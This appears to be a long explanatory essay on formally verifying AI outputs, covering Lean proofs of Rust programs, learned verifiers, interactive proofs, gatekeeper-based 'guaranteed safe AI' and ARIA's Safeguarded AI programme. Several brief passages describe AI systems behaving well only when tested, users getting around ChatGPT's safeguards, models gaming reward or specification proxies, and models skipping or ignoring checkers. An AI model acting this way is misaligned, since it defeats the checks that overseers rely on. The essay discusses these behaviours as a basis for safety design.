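2. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust program into Lean.
3. Lean runs the translation on the test inputs, and every output has to match Rust's.
4. Another agent reads the problem and the translated program and writes a theorem about the program.
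5. A system called EasyProver, built on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It can't change the statement, and comparator checks the result.

The translation keeps the machine's limits. An unsigned 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so if a program averages 4 billion and 4 billion by adding them and halving the sum, the addition overflows. In the Lean version, that addition returns a failure instead of a number. A proof that the program always returns an answer therefore has to show that no permitted input causes an overflow, a division by zero, or an attempt to read past the end of a list.

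Loops are the other main difficulty. The prover has to find a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "the list still has its original length", and show that it implies the final claim. This makes the proofs long. One 55-line Rust program needed a proof file of 1,167 lines.

Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 produced a program that passed the first three steps. The agents then wrote 11,533 theorems, and EasyProver had half an hour to prove each theorem in a sample of 2,000. It proved 1,054, or 52.7 percent. The rate was 66.7 percent for problems that LeetCode rates easy and 37.6 percent for hard ones. On older collections, EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, so those tests can no longer distinguish the best provers. The unproved theorems in the new sample aren't known to be false. For instance, EasyProver couldn't prove that a 66-line merge sort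 with eight loops always finishes without a failure.

The successful proofs vary a lot in what they establish. One program sorts the numbers in even positions from low to high and those in odd positions from high to low. The theorem about it states that the program always finishes and returns a list of the right length, but not that the list is in the right order. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The proof is still useful because it rules out crashes, but a user told that the sorting program had been "verified" would expect a proof that it sorts correctly.

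The phrase "real-world code" in the title also overstates how realistic the programs are. They are AI-written answers to exercises, and each is a single function without hash tables or stored state. The theorems are about Lean translations of these programs, and matching outputs on test inputs supports but does not prove that a translation behaves like the original. Even so, this is an advance on proving things about small functions written in Lean for the purpose.

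### Testing a verified program

lean-zip, a program for compressing files, shows what happens when somebody attacks software that comes with proofs. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. (On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data alone, so it doesn't guarantee that files get smaller.)

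*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent was given the program's code and tools for finding crashes and memory errors. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. The tools ran the program almost 106 million times on altered inputs and found two faults.

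One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it against the actual file. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.

The other was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum is too big and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them. A proof could have ruled out this mistake, like the overflow in the Rust example, but the runtime is written in C++ and belongs to the trusted base.

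Neither fault contradicts a theorem about lean-zip, and the tools found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from it. That is a good result for a kind of software with a long history of such errors. It also fits earlier studies of verified software. As kirancodes.me points out, Yang and colleagues tested the verified compiler CompCert in 2011 and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems and traces them to false assumptions that the proofs relied on.

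An attacker can exploit a flaw outside the verified part of a system, so a user needs to know where that part ends. The label "verified" is informative only with a list of the theorems proved and the code they cover.

### Claims about the physical world

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 8 metres per second every second stops after

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

Lean can certify this calculation and derive the formula from the laws of motion, but it can't certify that 8 is the right figure for the road. On a wet road the figure might be 4, and the car would need 50 metres to stop.

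An engineer can make the assumption explicit by proving that if the speed is at most 20 m/s and the brakes slow the car by at least 7 m/s², the car stops within 29 metres. This theorem is better because it covers a range of conditions, and the engineer can see from it what to measure. But only tests of brakes and roads can show that the real car meets those conditions, and those tests cover only some cars on some days. The theorem also assumes that the brakes engage at once and that the road is level.

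The Navier–Stokes result is a more striking example of a theorem about a model. Its flow reaches unlimited speed, which Scientific American notes is impossible in nature. The theorem is still correct because it is about the equations, which treat a fluid as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. OpenAI explains that such a blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't make the equations any more accurate.

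Formal models of physical systems also have much less to build on than pure mathematics. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts 351,397 definitions, theorems and other declarations in Mathlib and 8,205 in physlib, a physics library and the second largest of the 25 libraries it covers. More definitions would make physical claims easier to state but wouldn't remove the need for measurement, which is why proofs about AI systems that act in the world depend heavily on their world models.

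### Summaries, advice and moral judgments

Suppose an AI system summarizes a patient's notes in 200 words. A program can confirm the word count, check that each quotation appears in the notes, and compare the doses with the prescription record. If the summary gives a total dose, Lean can certify the addition. The summary could pass all these checks and still leave out something the next doctor needs to know, such as an allergy.

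The hospital could also require every summary to list all recorded allergies, and a program could check that too. Such rules are worth having, but each covers an omission that somebody anticipated. No finite list of rules that doctors have agreed on defines a good summary, because what matters depends on the patient and the reader.

Advice has the same problem, and it also depends on what the user wants. A system that recommends a new job might calculate correctly that the job pays $6,000 more a year after commuting costs. The calculation doesn't cover whether the money is worth two fewer evenings a week with the children. A formal model could include a weight for those evenings, but the proof would show only that the recommendation follows from the weight.

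A formal proof can show that a moral judgment follows from its premises. Lean can derive "this is wrong" from "all lying is wrong" and "this is a lie". People who think some white lies are acceptable will reject the first premise, and the derivation gives them no reason to change their minds. Formalizing the argument may still help by revealing a premise that it needs but its author didn't mention.

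### Answering only with a proof

A developer could build a system that answers only when it has a proof that a kernel accepts. If the specification is right and the trusted base works, the system never gives a wrong answer. The drawback is lower *coverage*, the share of questions it answers. On the sample of theorems about Rust programs, such a system would have answered 52.7 percent of the time. Using the proofs submitted by October 2026, it could have confirmed the main results of 40 of the 207 *Annals* papers, or 19 percent. It could not have confirmed the rest, though presumably nearly all of them are true as well.

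Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that some silence is unavoidable. Take a system A that examines programs and answers "always finishes", "doesn't always finish" or "don't know". In the simplest version of the argument, A always reaches an answer. Now write a program G that runs A on G itself:

- If A answers that G always finishes, G loops forever.
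- If A gives either of the other answers, G stops.

A would be wrong to answer "always finishes", because G would then loop, and wrong to answer "doesn't always finish", because G would then stop. If A never makes a false claim, it must therefore answer "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A to make no false claims can thus prove that G finishes, but A itself can't give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan define an artificial general intelligence as a system that can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They conclude that no such system can both make no false claims and be trusted to make none. This is correct under their definitions, but G is a contrived program. They acknowledge that a second system could answer the question about G, though it would have its own version of G. They also acknowledge that A might still solve a vast number of interesting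 problems. In practice, when a system gives users no answer, the causes are more ordinary, such as missing definitions, weak provers and time limits. Better libraries and models can make these failures less common.

How often a user should accept getting no answer depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose acting on a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, and doing nothing does neither. Then acting on an answer does more good than harm on average only if the answer is more than 99 percent likely to be right. For code that protects bank transfers, no answer may be the better choice, while a mathematician looking for ideas can tolerate many wrong ones. A learned verifier will give a verdict in either case, but the user can apply this rule only if somebody has measured how often such verdicts are right.

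### Verdicts without ground truth

Developers can test a learned verifier only on answers with known verdicts, and they can create some by adding errors to accurate summaries. For example, they might take 300 accurate summaries of patients' notes, change one dose in each, and count how many the verifier rejects. If it rejects all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of changed doses. The test doesn't measure how often the verifier overlooks a missing allergy or a misleading emphasis.

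For predictions, developers can save the verifier's verdicts and score them once the outcome is known. This works less well for advice, because someone who takes a new job never learns how staying in the old one would have gone and so can't fully compare the two.

People may never agree on the answers to moral questions. A verifier trained on a panel's opinions might match the panel on 90 percent of new cases. That is useful to someone who has chosen the panel as an authority, as a hospital might choose its ethics committee. But the remaining 10 percent doesn't measure how often the verifier is wrong, because nobody has established that the panel was right. The same verifier might match another panel on only 60 percent of cases.

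Developers can test a verifier without knowing the correct verdicts by writing each case in two versions that differ only in wording and so deserve the same verdict. If the verifier approves one version and rejects the other, one of those verdicts is wrong. A verifier that gives conflicting verdicts on 20 percent of the pairs is therefore wrong on at least 10 percent of the versions. The test gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, because a verifier that approves everything never gives conflicting verdicts.

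## Systems that combine a kernel with a learned verifier

Systems that turn ordinary mathematical claims into formal proofs usually need both kinds of check, because a kernel can check the proof but a model or a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim. Meta's textbook translations and the EconCSLib library, for example, used Lean to check the proofs and mostly AI systems to check the statements. How far a user can trust the result depends on which check is decisive at each step.

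### From claim to verdict

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, give an example that passes through every step. The problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. A model answers 1152. In Lean, slightly tidied, this claim becomes

```
theorem max_value :
    sSup {z : ℝ | ∃ x y : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 3*x + 4*y < 72 ∧
      z = x*y*(72 - 3*x - 4*y)} = 1152 := by
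  sorry
```

where `sSup` is the least upper bound of a set. For the proof, note that 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y are positive and add up to 72, so their product is at most 24³, or 13,824. That product is 12 times the expression in the problem, which is therefore at most 1152. It reaches 1152 when x = 8 and y = 6.

| Step | Who or what does the work | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "the largest value is 1152" | A model proposes the answer | Nobody yet |
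| Formal statement | A model translates the claim | Lean checks that it compiles; a model or a person checks its meaning |
| Proof | A model writes it | The kernel |
| Verdict | A program accepts if the checks above pass | Nobody, unless the user repeats the checks |

Suppose the translator omits the condition that x and y are positive. Large negative values then make the expression arbitrarily large, and Lean defines `sSup` as 0 for a set of real numbers with no upper bound. The kernel would therefore accept a proof that the "largest value" is 0, and only a check of the statement's meaning could prevent this.

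### An error bound for the pipeline

Suppose a claim is false but the pipeline accepts it. If the formal statement is faithful, it is false too, so the kernel has accepted an invalid proof. If the statement is unfaithful, the meaning check has passed a bad translation. At least one of these errors must have happened, so for false claims

chance of acceptance ≤ chance that an unfaithful translation is passed + chance that the kernel accepts an invalid proof

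To see which part matters more, suppose the translator is unfaithful 10 percent of the time and the meaning check passes 20 percent of unfaithful translations. The chance that an unfaithful translation gets through is then 2 percent. If the kernel accepts an invalid proof one time in a million, the total chance of error is 2.0001 percent. A perfect kernel would reduce it to 2 percent, whereas a meaning check that passed half as many unfaithful translations would reduce it to about 1 percent. Even a kernel that failed one time in a thousand would add only 0.1 percentage points.

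The true rate can be lower than the bound, because an unfaithful statement leads to a false acceptance only if the prover can prove it. But retrying raises the rate. No valid proof exists for a faithful translation of a false claim, so a system that keeps translating the claim until a proof succeeds will normally stop only at an unfaithful translation. If a false claim has a 2 percent chance of passing on each of eight independent tries, its chance of passing at least once is about 15 percent.

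### Lean decides which answers to reward

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, built JURY-RL to train models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model being trained writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A translation model writes up to eight Lean versions of the claim that this answer is correct. Another model picks one that it judges faithful to the claim, and a prover tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

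If no proof succeeds, the answer may still be right, so the system slightly penalizes the most common answer and bases the reward for each other answer on how many solutions share it. In the researchers' worked example, four solutions give the answer a, three give b and one gives c. Each solution with a gets −0.025, each with b gets 0.108, and the one with c gets −0.225. Nothing has shown that b is right, because only the votes determine the reward in these cases. In one training run, this fallback rule applied to 47 percent of candidates at the start and 29 percent after 400 steps.

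The fallback still helps, because it stops the model from settling on a popular wrong answer. When the researchers rewarded the most common answer even though Lean had not confirmed it, scores fell by about 6 points on average. Under this change, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the problems from two years of the AIME competition. With the normal fallback, the same model averaged 43.9 percent on nine benchmarks, the same as when it was trained with the answer key. Training on the verdicts of a language-model judge gave 41.6 percent.

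These are good results for training, but the pipeline's verdicts are far less certain than a proof. Every answer it accepted had a Lean proof, yet only 84.5 percent of them were right, compared with 75.9 percent for the judge. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to translation and the check on it. The pipeline also accepted fewer of the right answers than the judge did, 88.0 percent against 96.1 percent.

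Their own figures for the model that checks translations support this explanation. From the accuracy, precision and recall they report on MATH problems, one can calculate that about 20 in 100 translations were unfaithful and that the model passed about 11 of those 20. The same calculation gives false-acceptance rates of about 48 and 19 percent on two outside collections of translations. A better kernel would make almost no difference when the check on meaning is this weak.

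One likely reason training worked so well despite so many wrong rewards is that the model being trained supplies only an answer. It doesn't write the Lean statement, so it has little opportunity to learn which wording leads to a mistranslation that earns a reward. A model rewarded for its own translations would have much more opportunity to learn this.

### A judge decides whether the theorem is the right one

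Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, take on a harder task, which is to translate a research-level theorem together with its proof. They want the result to have four properties:

- Lean accepts the code.
- The proof is complete, with no `sorry`.
- The formal theorem means the same as the original.
- The formal proof follows the original argument.

Lean can certify the first two. The others compare Lean code with English, which the researchers say requires a judge.

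Training did not need a judge to assess the theorem's meaning, because each problem came with a reference version in Lean. The reward depended heavily on whether Lean's automatic tactics could prove the new statement equivalent to the reference. An unfinished proof of a matching theorem earned 0.50, more than the 0.30 for a complete proof of a non-matching one. This gives the system less incentive to change the theorem to make it easier.

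The 771 test theorems had no public Lean versions. Of these, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook. Two leading AI models served as judges. Each compared the Lean statement with the Mizar version where there was one, and an English translation of the Lean with the original English. A translation passed only if both models approved both comparisons. Each system had four attempts per theorem, and one success was enough:

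| System | Compiled | Also judged faithful, proof complete |
|---|---|---|
| AIPROVER alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, using AIPROVER | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, using Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, using AIPROVER | 100.0% | 79.8% |

(Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Numina-Lean-Agent is another system built for Lean.)

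The best combination produced code that compiled for every theorem, so the drop to 79.8 percent comes entirely from the judges' rejections. Unfinished proofs did not contribute, since the figure is the same if `sorry` is allowed. For the strongest systems, the hard part is now writing code that the judges accept as matching the theorem's meaning.

The judges' errors could raise or lower these percentages. Requiring four approvals makes it harder for an unfaithful translation to pass, but also easier for a faithful one to be rejected. A system that gets four attempts at each theorem has four chances to get an unfaithful translation approved. The English for the Mizar theorems may also contain errors, because an AI agent wrote it.

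Jana and colleagues didn't score whether the proofs followed the original arguments, because they think there is no reliable way to check this. A pass in AIPROVER's evaluation is therefore evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof is correct. The Navier–Stokes mismatches showed the same limit.

Changes to the software around the model also improved compilation more than faithfulness. The researchers had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite that software and kept the versions that scored best. With the model unchanged, the share of theorems that compiled rose from 57.6 to 84.4 percent, while the share with faithful, complete translations rose from 15.7 to 22.6 percent. Training the model as well raised the share with faithful, complete translations to 36.7 percent.

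### Lean labels the training data

A kernel can also help a learned verifier without checking any answers that users see. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) describes a verifier trained on the Lean compiler's error messages. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes using Z3, an automatic logic solver, to label steps, and also using the proof assistant Isabelle.

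Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, extended the idea to proofs in ordinary language. They asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered steps, writing each step in both English and Lean. The models couldn't run Lean, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. Lean then checked the steps in order. English steps were labelled correct until the first one whose Lean version failed, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. In one proof about groups, step 5 contains the unjustified claim that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, so steps 1 to 4 are labelled correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect.

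The method produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without any human labelling. If Lean accepts a step, the formal step is valid, but a rejection may mean either that the mathematics is wrong or that the model named a lemma incorrectly. The researchers therefore used another model to separate mathematical errors from errors in the Lean code, and discarded proofs that failed only because of the code.

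Claude Opus 5 audited the labels. Before the last round of filtering, it disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The filtering removed the worst categories, but in each of the two largest that remained, Opus judged 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. Opus may be wrong about some of them, but a verifier trained on these labels probably learns to reject some sound steps.

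The labels were still useful. The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, either on Lean labels or on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected in 2023. The scores below are percentages, though each test measures accuracy differently:

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
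| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the Lean training data, so the other tests are better evidence. ProcessBench is the exception to the pattern. Its short solutions resemble the human-labelled ones, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if the gap makes the solution invalid. The two training sets also differ in content as well as labels, since only one consists of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean.

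When the new verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 32.4 percent expected from random choice. After training, the verifier judges proofs without Lean.

Kernel labels also don't guarantee that a model's explanations are honest. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a small model so that its internal state while writing an explanation would reveal whether Lean accepts a proof. A simple classifier could then read the verdict from that state correctly on all 200 test examples. In a similar experiment on computer code, the classifier reached 98.6 percent accuracy, but the model's fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms and so didn't show why the verdict was right.

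### A trained prover and a fixed verifier

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Noga Amit and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier that is not learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the approach as one where developers train the model that answers and proves, while people specify the verifier by hand as a fixed algorithm. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover. Developers separately measure how often the trained model convinces it on typical inputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this approach with training both the prover and the verifier.

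The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could never supply integer multipliers that give 3, however it was trained, because every sum of integer multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. A model with the right answer might still fail to find −1 and 3, but then the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

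Other verifiers use random tests. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with a thousand rows and columns. Recomputing the product the usual way takes about a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test, which picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 independent tests will all miss the error less than once in a million times. The model must give C before the verifier picks r, so it can't tailor C to the test. A theorem guarantees this limit on the error rate for every prover, whereas a learned verifier's error rate is only measured.

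In a full interactive proof, the verifier asks a series of questions and the prover answers each one. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) notes that the definition extends from yes-or-no questions to claims that a function f outputs y on input x. Adi Shamir proved that the yes-or-no problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. This class is very large, but an honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

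*Doubly-efficient* proofs remove that obstacle for some problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines them as proofs in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier takes little longer than it needs to read the input. The user can make the chance of the verifier being fooled as small as they like, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. The best-known protocol, by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, suits calculations with many parallel steps arranged in relatively few layers. Researchers have also developed protocols for specific tasks, such as linear algebra (*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra*, 2014) and checking whether a system model has a stated property (*iSMC*, 2026).

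All of these verifiers need an exact definition of a correct output, so none of them can judge a summary of a patient's notes.

### Should a symbolic checker always have the final say?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for using a symbolic checker, a program that applies explicit rules, when people can specify hard constraints, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. They call a system certified only if every output passes such a check before it reaches the user.

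The main evidence comes from Sudoku. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3 percent of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, but only 3.2 percent of puzzles with 17 to 34. The best purely neural solver in the comparison, AKOrN, solved 89.5 percent of the harder puzzles after thousands of attempts at each. More computation raised the average but didn't show which grids were wrong. A simple checker can identify the wrong grids in less than a microsecond, and an ordinary solver can then solve those puzzles.

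The argument is convincing for Sudoku, though the ordinary solver could solve the puzzles alone, taking about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. Delivery routing is a better example of a neural network and a checker working together. On routes with 100 stops and fixed time windows, one neural method broke the constraints 38.22 percent of the time. A later method that repeatedly revises its routes reduced this to 0.03 percent within ten rounds.

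Kong and colleagues also want the check outside the model's control. If a language model decides when to call a checker, it may answer without calling it or ignore the result. A program that withholds every unchecked output prevents both problems. Similarly, the Lean tool comparator keeps the prover from choosing which theorem gets checked.

Kong and colleagues' reply about translation is less convincing. They write that a system is still certified if a language model translates the claim and a sound kernel checks the proof. JURY-RL's verifier fits this description, and about 15 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. They also point to a prover that solved 95.08 percent of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, but miniF2F supplies the formal statements, so that result doesn't test translation. Similarly, if a network reads a Sudoku puzzle from a photograph and mistakes a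 3 for an 8, the checker can certify a correct solution to a different puzzle.

Work on these systems has shown that a symbolic checker should decide whether an output meets the stated constraints. If a model wrote those constraints, any errors it made in them remain in the result.

### When nobody can write the specification

Kong and colleagues set a threshold of less than 1 percent for the violation rate, and they object that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to meet it. They give no figure for judges, but the measurements on proofs mostly support them. Even the strict panel of two trained graders accepted 1.1 percent of wrong olympiad proofs, while rejecting four in five correct ones.

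That is a good reason to prefer a kernel when one is available, but it is a weaker objection to a learned judge where no formal specification exists, because the alternative may be no check at all. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI-written patient summaries omit something important, and a judge approves 20 of the faulty ones and 810 of the 900 good ones. Of the 830 approved summaries, 2.4 percent are faulty, compared with 10 percent of the original 1,000. The judge misses the 1 percent threshold by a wide margin but still removes four fifths of the faulty summaries.

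Whether 2.4 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to the approved summaries. If a doctor reads them all, the judge saves time by sending the worst ones back. If nobody reads them, 20 patients are at risk, and the hospital may do better to keep paying people to write the summaries.

Kong and colleagues discuss domains where people can specify some of the constraints. In their example, drug discovery, a program can enforce the rules about how atoms bond while a learned model estimates whether a molecule is toxic. A hospital could similarly use a program to reject any summary with a wrong dose, regardless of the learned judge's verdict, and use the judge to check for omissions.

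## Provable-safety and learned-verifier programs compared

Two research programs try to extend the checks on single answers to AI systems that take thousands of actions a day, such as one that runs a chemical plant. A doctor can send back a bad summary of a patient's notes, but a chemical spill can't be undone. Provable safety aims to prove in advance that the system will stay within acceptable limits. The learned-verifier program trains AI systems to justify their actions in a form that weaker models and people can judge, and relies on measured error rates.

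### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave that name to a family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model.

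This verifier is whatever method produces the guarantee, not a trained judge. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computing time.

The researchers begin with the limits of testing. Testers can find unsafe behaviour, but they can't show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users still got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that can recognize a test might also behave well only during tests.

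Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but not specifically for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

### A tank that must stay below 90 °C

Suppose an AI system heats a tank of liquid that must never be hotter than 90 °C. Once a minute, the system reads the temperature T and chooses u, the number of degrees of heating to add. An engineer writes this world model:

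next temperature = T + u − (T − 20)/10 + d

The room is at 20 °C, and each minute the tank loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. The last term, d, is a disturbance of up to 1 degree in either direction. The safety specification is that every reading is at most 90.

The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands, so the engineer puts a small program, a *gatekeeper*, between the network and the heater. It passes on the network's request if

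0.9T + u + 3 ≤ 90

and otherwise turns the heater off for that minute.

The left side is the highest temperature that the model allows a minute later, so a request that passes is safe. If the heater is off and the tank is at 90 or below, the next reading is at most 0.9 × 90 + 3, or 84. A tank that starts at or below 90 therefore stays there. In Lean, the first of these two cases is

```
theorem gate_safe (T u d : ℝ) (hd : d ≤ 1)
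    (gate : 9 * T / 10 + u + 3 ≤ 90) :
    T + u - (T - 20) / 10 + d ≤ 90 := by
  linarith
```

The theorem holds for any request the network makes, so nobody has to look inside the network. The gatekeeper also lets the network add up to 15 degrees at 80 °C and up to 6 at 90 °C.

### What the proof assumes

The real tank can still overheat. If someone adds insulation that halves the heat loss, the gatekeeper will still allow 6 degrees of heating at 90 °C, and the tank could reach 93.5 °C. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too low, a tank at 90 °C could reach 92.7 °C. The proof also assumes that the heater carries out the gatekeeper's commands, that the liquid doesn't react and produce heat, and that nothing dangerous happens between readings. It doesn't provide evidence that 90 °C was the right limit.

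The engineer can allow for uncertainty by widening the model. If the heat loss may be anywhere from 5 to 10 percent of the difference, the proof has to cover the worst case, and the heating allowed at 90 °C drops from 6 degrees to 2.5. The wider model is more likely to include the real tank, but it makes the system less useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to account for a model that may be wrong. If the chance that it fails is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least

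(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is 99.86 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. Nobody can prove the value of ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience with real tanks. This guarantee therefore also depends on a measured error rate.

### Levels of assurance

The framework grades world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scales are separate, so level 3 on one is not equivalent to level 3 on the other.

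| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The judgment of a group of people |
| 2 | A learned model that people can test against known scientific models | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
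| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | A formal rule that uses neural networks to recognize some concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI systems assemble from parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete statement of everything people might want |

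The tank's specification is at level 3, and its world model is also at level 3 if experts have audited that model. A learned verifier that applies the rule "do not harm anyone" is at level 2 on the specification scale, so the two programs overlap.

Specifications at the higher levels quickly become difficult to write. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm and model what people do with advice. A developer could use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand a system that optimizes strongly against it.

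### Is provable safety the only path?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in the subtitle of their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The claim is attractive because a system far more intelligent than its makers might find a weakness that every human tester missed, but even such a system can't do what a correct proof rules out.

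Both men also helped write the 2024 paper, which uses a broader idea of a guarantee. It accepts limits on probability and, where nobody can find a proof, estimates of those limits. It also presents its approaches as a portfolio. But it argues that some approach of this kind will be necessary for the most dangerous systems, so the difference is smaller than the subtitle suggests.

The tank example shows why it is hard to defend Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only provable safety will work. A proof rules out overheating in the model, but any conclusion about the real tank also requires measurements. Provable safety therefore fails for physical systems if measured evidence is never good enough. If such evidence is sometimes good enough, Tegmark and Omohundro need a further argument that no other method can use it successfully.

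### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

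By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists 22 funded theory projects, which together are to define formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

ARIA then cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the abilities the competition was meant to fund, and thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

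The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says one reason is that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers less protection if anyone can get a dangerous model that doesn't have one. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds another reason in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, writing that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time.

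The programme now has two parts. One is an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents build formal models and prove things about them. The other applies such methods to real software and hardware and has £22 million for eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving its security properties. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a proof removes only bugs that violate the specification, which may be incomplete. ARIA's funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still invites proposals, and the programme ends in late 2027.

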